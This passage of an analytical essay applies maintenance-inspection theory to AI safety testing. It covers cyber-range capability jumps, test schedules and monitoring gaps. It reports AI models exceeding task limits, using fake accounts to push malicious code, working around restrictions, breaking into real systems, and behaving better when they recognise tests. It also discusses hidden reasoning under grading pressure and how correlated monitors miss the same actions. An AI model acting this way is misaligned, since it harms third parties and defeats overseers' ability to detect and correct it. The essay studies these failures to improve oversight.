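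None of the six patterns fits these results well. The closest mechanical comparison is the gearbox that breaks under a severe jolt, but those jolts happen independently of one another. One accepted cheat can lead to the next, so the failures come in clusters. A failure rate measured before the first cheat may therefore be far too low afterward.

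## What the maintenance findings mean for inspecting AI models

AI developers test their models at intervals for dangerous abilities and unwanted behavior, much as mechanics inspect an engine mount for cracks. The maintenance findings suggest an argument against relying on such tests:

1. Periodic inspection prevents a failure only if a detectable sign comes first, by a fairly consistent time.
2. Many failures in machines that engineers understand well come without such a sign.
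3. Engineers understand the failure modes of AI models less well than those of machines.
4. Periodic testing alone therefore cannot assure the safety of AI models.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, reach a similar conclusion from long experience with safety-critical software. Engineers can show that a flight-control computer meets its specification because they know how it works in every circumstance. Such knowledge is "seldom feasible for learned behaviours". When engineers can give only weak assurance for one component, they normally add another to compensate. Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of this practice in the company and national AI safety frameworks they examined, which relied on weaker methods such as simulated attacks on the model and further training to correct it.

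### How well the premises hold

The requirement for consistent warning is too strict, because inspection is still useful, though less reliable, when warning times vary. In Christer's delay-time model, inspections spaced at half the average warning time catch about four faults in five, even when warning times vary widely. However, a developer who fears a catastrophe cannot accept missing one fault in five.

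Inspecting a model also differs from inspecting a bearing because a model's weights don't change in use. If tests correctly show on Monday that a model cannot break into a certain network with certain tools, it still cannot do so with those tools on Friday. Abilities grow mainly during training and from one release to the next, or when users find better tools and instructions. For a dangerous ability, the P-F interval therefore runs across a developer's successive models, not the life of one model.

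The best evidence for the second premise is that more than a third of Google's failed hard drives had no recorded sign of trouble. The flat age curves of aircraft components don't support the premise, because they don't show whether failures came with warning. Drives are only one kind of machine, so we can say that many failures come without a sign, but not that most do.

Signs of a fault can be hard to read in a machine with built-in AI. *Meets Expectations*, by Borth, Tiemann and Barbini, describes a self-driving car whose scratched camera lens makes its AI detect fewer pedestrians. If the scratch appears as the season changes and the weather gets clearer, the detection rate may not fall at all. The AI also sometimes fails on an image almost identical to one it handled correctly, so a single miss is not evidence of a fault.

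But Borth and colleagues also describe a partial remedy. If the camera detects a pedestrian at 10 meters whom it should have detected at 20, the late detection reveals a problem, even though nobody knows how many pedestrians were on the road. Google's researchers likewise could measure that a scan error made failure 39 times more likely without knowing why. A poorly understood failure can therefore still give warning, though developers don't know how much they will get.

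That uncertainty is enough to support the conclusion, because inspectors who don't know the warning time can't show that they inspect often enough. The conclusion is also modest. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers tests of the models, but also monitoring of the company's internal use of them, isolation of test systems and protection of the weights from theft. It is harder to say how much the tests add, which differs between failure modes.

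### A dangerous ability: breaking into a hardened network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures AI models' hacking ability on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated company networks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a small and weakly defended network. On December 1 it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), with results from a much harder range that has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with a security firm, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

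| OpenAI model | Completed runs that solved Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

At 95% confidence, twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least 78%, and eleven in eleven imply at least 76%. On this test, the ability went from undetectable to dependable between one model and its successor. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

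A real attack on a company would probably be harder, because AISI switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. If GPT-5.6 Sol worked under the same conditions, they do less to explain the gap between the models.

Easier tests had shown signs of the change. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and a later version in six. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it three times. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, gives results on 226 separate hacking challenges. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them (38%), a sharp rise, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved 34 (15%).

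An all-or-nothing test can make steady progress look sudden. For example, The Last Ones has 32 steps. Suppose that any mistake ends the attempt and that a model has the same chance of getting each step right.

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99.5% | 85% |

An inspector who recorded only complete solutions would see almost none when each step succeeded 90% of the time, then near-certain success not long afterward. Counting successful steps would reveal the change much earlier, just as an eddy current probe finds a crack long before it can be seen with a flashlight. The figures are only an illustration, because real agents can often recover from mistakes.

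Hacking ability therefore meets Nowlan and Heap's condition that inspectors can detect the failure as it develops. It also comes close to meeting their condition that engineers can define a potential failure and detect it with an explicit task. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets two levels, "High" and "Critical", and the lower one, High, can serve as the potential failure. A model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, said during testing that it could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra, and rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical at its launch.

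Nobody has shown that the warning time is consistent. If the first complete solution of The Last Ones was the warning sign and the solution of Zero Energy was the failure, the warning time was at most about seven months, from April to AISI's tests in November. One interval is too little evidence for setting an inspection schedule. Outsiders also can't inspect a model's progress between releases, but a developer can inspect more often by testing unfinished versions during training.

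### A misaligned behavior: exceeding the limits of a task

A model is *misaligned* when it acts against its developer's intentions. In a separate AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and AISI had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

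There were some warning signs of this behavior, so inspectors could detect the fault in at least some models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the year's incidents partly to motivated reasoning and partly to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes about each model's tests.

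The other two conditions are not met. Anthropic had seen the tendencies but had no rule for how much of either should stop a model's use, so the potential failure is undefined. The time from the first sign to real harm is also unknown and may vary widely. Given the same task, the same model stayed within its limits in 34 runs and broke them in nine. Within a single run, the warning might be a few lines of reasoning written just before the act.

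Models are easier to test repeatedly than machines, because a developer can run many copies at once and repeat a test thousands of times. An airline would need some 2,000 years of flying to rule out a very rare failure. If all 43 runs had been clean, AISI could have been 95% confident only that the fault occurred in fewer than about 7% of runs. With 3,000 clean runs, the limit falls to 0.1%. Even a very low rate can matter, because a fault that occurs once in 10,000 tasks will occur 100 times a day in a model that performs a million tasks daily.

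Repeating tests helps much less if models behave better when they recognize a test. Suppose a model exceeds its limits in one real task out of 1,000 but never when it knows it is in a test, and it recognizes 95% of tests. Only 150 of 3,000 test runs can then reveal the fault, and the chance of seeing it at least once is 14%, compared with 95% if the model recognized none of the tests. If it recognizes every test, more runs will not reveal the fault.

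METR (2026) raised this problem in March, in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, warning that the model's recognition that it was being tested might have weakened the results of the alignment assessment. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that such recognition may be more common than it believes.

Researchers can look for the problem inside the model, because anyone who holds the weights can record every number the model computes. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes suppressing internal patterns linked to recognizing a test, after which the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Mechanics have no comparable way to examine a bearing. The experiment also confirmed that ordinary tests had made the model look better than it was, and the researchers may have missed some relevant patterns.

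Training can remove a warning sign as well. Mowshowitz's commentary on the August report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists among that report's disclosures that Anthropic had exposed models' written reasoning to "grading pressure". If training penalizes reasoning that looks bad, a model may stop writing that reasoning down before it stops acting on it. The written reasoning would then look better to a monitor even though the model's behavior had not improved.

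The incidents of 2026 may be early signs of something worse. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) drew on that attack and others to discuss how to anticipate later ones. Such incidents reduce the problem Resnikoff identified, that the most useful failure data come from disasters nobody can allow. But the broken MD-11 bearings were also early signs, and they didn't prevent anything because Boeing had judged them harmless.

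### Test schedules as inspection intervals

The developers' first safety policies were much like inspection schedules. In them, the developers measured growth in *effective compute*, the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods.

| Policy | When to test | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | At every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | Sixfold |
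| OpenAI, December 2023 | At every twofold increase, or after a major advance in method | No figure |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | At every sixfold increase, and after every three months of further training | "Adequate", with no figure |

Anthropic designed its tests to raise the alarm when it expected a model to need another sixfold increase in effective compute to become dangerous. That sixfold margin corresponds to the P-F interval in maintenance, and the fourfold increase between tests corresponds to the inspection interval. If a model was just below the alarm level at one test, its effective compute would have grown fourfold by the next, leaving a factor of 1.5 before the expected danger point. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the model would reach that point in about two months. Anthropic would have had to finish its tests and put protections in place within that time, or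 stop training.

The schedule also left little room for a test to miss a dangerous model. A sixfold interval always contains one test but contains a second only about 29% of the time. If each test independently has an 80% chance of catching a dangerous model, the schedule misses about 15% of such models. The half-interval rule would require a test at every increase of about 2.4 times. OpenAI's twofold interval would satisfy that rule if its margin were also sixfold.

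All this assumes that danger grows smoothly with effective compute. Anthropic's August 2026 report lists among its limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". The factor of six was a judgment, because nobody had a record of past failures from which to estimate the margin. But it was stated, and an outsider could check it against later models.

Later policies contain fewer such numbers. Anthropic lengthened its interval from three months to six in October 2024. Its third policy, from February 2026, centers on public risk reports every three to six months, and the first two reports appeared in February and August. Google DeepMind's 2025 revisions kept the idea of an early alarm but dropped the sixfold figure. OpenAI's 2025 framework ties testing mainly to the release of a new model or a significant change in how people can use it. A model that reaches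 the Critical level needs safeguards during development, so a test just before release would come too late.

AI agents can improve a lot in the six months between reports. METR found that their time horizons rose about sixfold in nine months, which is equivalent to a 3.3-fold rise in six months. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that the company is developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. If time horizons also grew twice as fast, they would rise 11-fold between reports. An interval defined by a set amount of growth, rather than a number of months, would shorten automatically. However, METR's measure rises fairly smoothly, so it is easier to forecast than success on a single hard test.

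There is a good case for periodic reports on a whole company. METR (2026) considers them "much more promising" for assessing misalignment than the usual assessment of one model at its public release. Developers use their strongest models internally before release, so an assessment at release can miss months of internal use. Anthropic's August report, for example, covered an unreleased model.

A more serious weakness is that a test cannot measure further gains once models reach its top score. A tread gauge that cannot measure below 3 mm has the same defect, because it gives the same reading for every tire worn past that point. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the February report's case that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. Models had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so the case rested mainly on a survey of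 16 staff. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, and asked Anthropic for measures that would give earlier warning.

By August, the disagreement was about the early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a developer and an expert reviewer with extensive access can disagree about whether models have crossed the threshold, it does not yet define a potential failure clearly enough.

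In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk from misalignment low. Their main reason was that the models' abilities were still limited, not that safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was brief and relied on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

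By this reasoning, limited ability keeps the risk low only until a sufficiently capable model arrives, and the Zero Energy results show how quickly a limit can disappear. The tests would then have to detect misalignment itself, which the reviewers doubted they could do.

### Substitutes for failure-finding, redundancy and redesign

When maintainers cannot rely on warning signs before a failure, they check for failures that have already happened, add backups or change the design. AI developers have begun to do all three.

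Several of the failures in 2026 went unnoticed at first. Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal, and the site had marked the tip as spam. But according to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". No test before release could have shortened that delay, because someone had to look for the failure after it happened.

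Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such a search. Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests that were supposed to have no internet access. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. It missed a fourth, from January, because it left out the set of transcripts containing that incident, which Anthropic discovered only in August. Reading the scanned transcripts more carefully would not have helped, just as repeating an inspection does not reveal a crack hidden under a bracket.

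Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A simple first stage filtered for signs of internet access and sent 9.2 million of them, about 2%, to Claude for review. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. Testing an inspection method on known faults is sensible, but finding four out of four is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 47%. The rate could be even lower for incidents unlike those four.

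Protective software needs the same kind of checking. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous chemical and biological requests. Like a dead fire detector, a classifier that misses some of its inputs causes no trouble until a dangerous request arrives. Sending the classifier known dangerous requests every week would reveal most such gaps within days, if the test requests follow the same route as real ones.

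Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding redundancy through guards, which are separate, simpler mechanisms that engineers can verify and that keep a system within safe limits. Cutting off a model's internet access is one such guard, because it works even if nobody understands the model. Anthropic has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and AISI no longer allows it as standard in cyber tests. But in the four incidents Anthropic studied, the isolation was a hidden function that nobody had checked, and it had failed through a misconfiguration.

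Extra copies of a model make poor backups. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions, and their misses are independent, only 1% of harmful actions get past both. If the second monitor is a copy of the first and reads the same text, both may miss the same 10%. A monitor from another company would probably share fewer faults, though different companies train their models on much of the same text. Bloomfield and Rushby use the phrase "the fox guarding the henhouse" to describe correcting an unsafe model by adjusting the model itself.

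Reliability-centered maintenance requires an owner to redesign a machine, or stop using it, when no maintenance task makes a deadly failure unlikely enough. AI policies leave developers more freedom. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a criticism from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who objects that Anthropic's third policy abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the change was necessary for flexibility and argues that the company is far more effective at raising industry standards if it is at the frontier. He may be right about influence, but that wouldn't reduce the risk from a model that nobody can show to be safe.

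Developers redesign models voluntarily. OpenAI changed the training data and the grading of answers for GPT-6 Astra, and reports that the model stays within its authorized limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model also solved the network that GPT-5.6 Sol could not. A good record for an old model is weak evidence about its replacement, because a new model can change in many ways at once, whereas a redesigned pump usually differs from the old one in a few known parts.

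It can also be hard to tell whether a redesign has worked. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic's newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because training improved or because the models got better at recognizing tests. Improved training would have made the fault rarer, but if the models have only learned to recognize tests, the fault remains and inspectors no longer see the behavior that revealed it.
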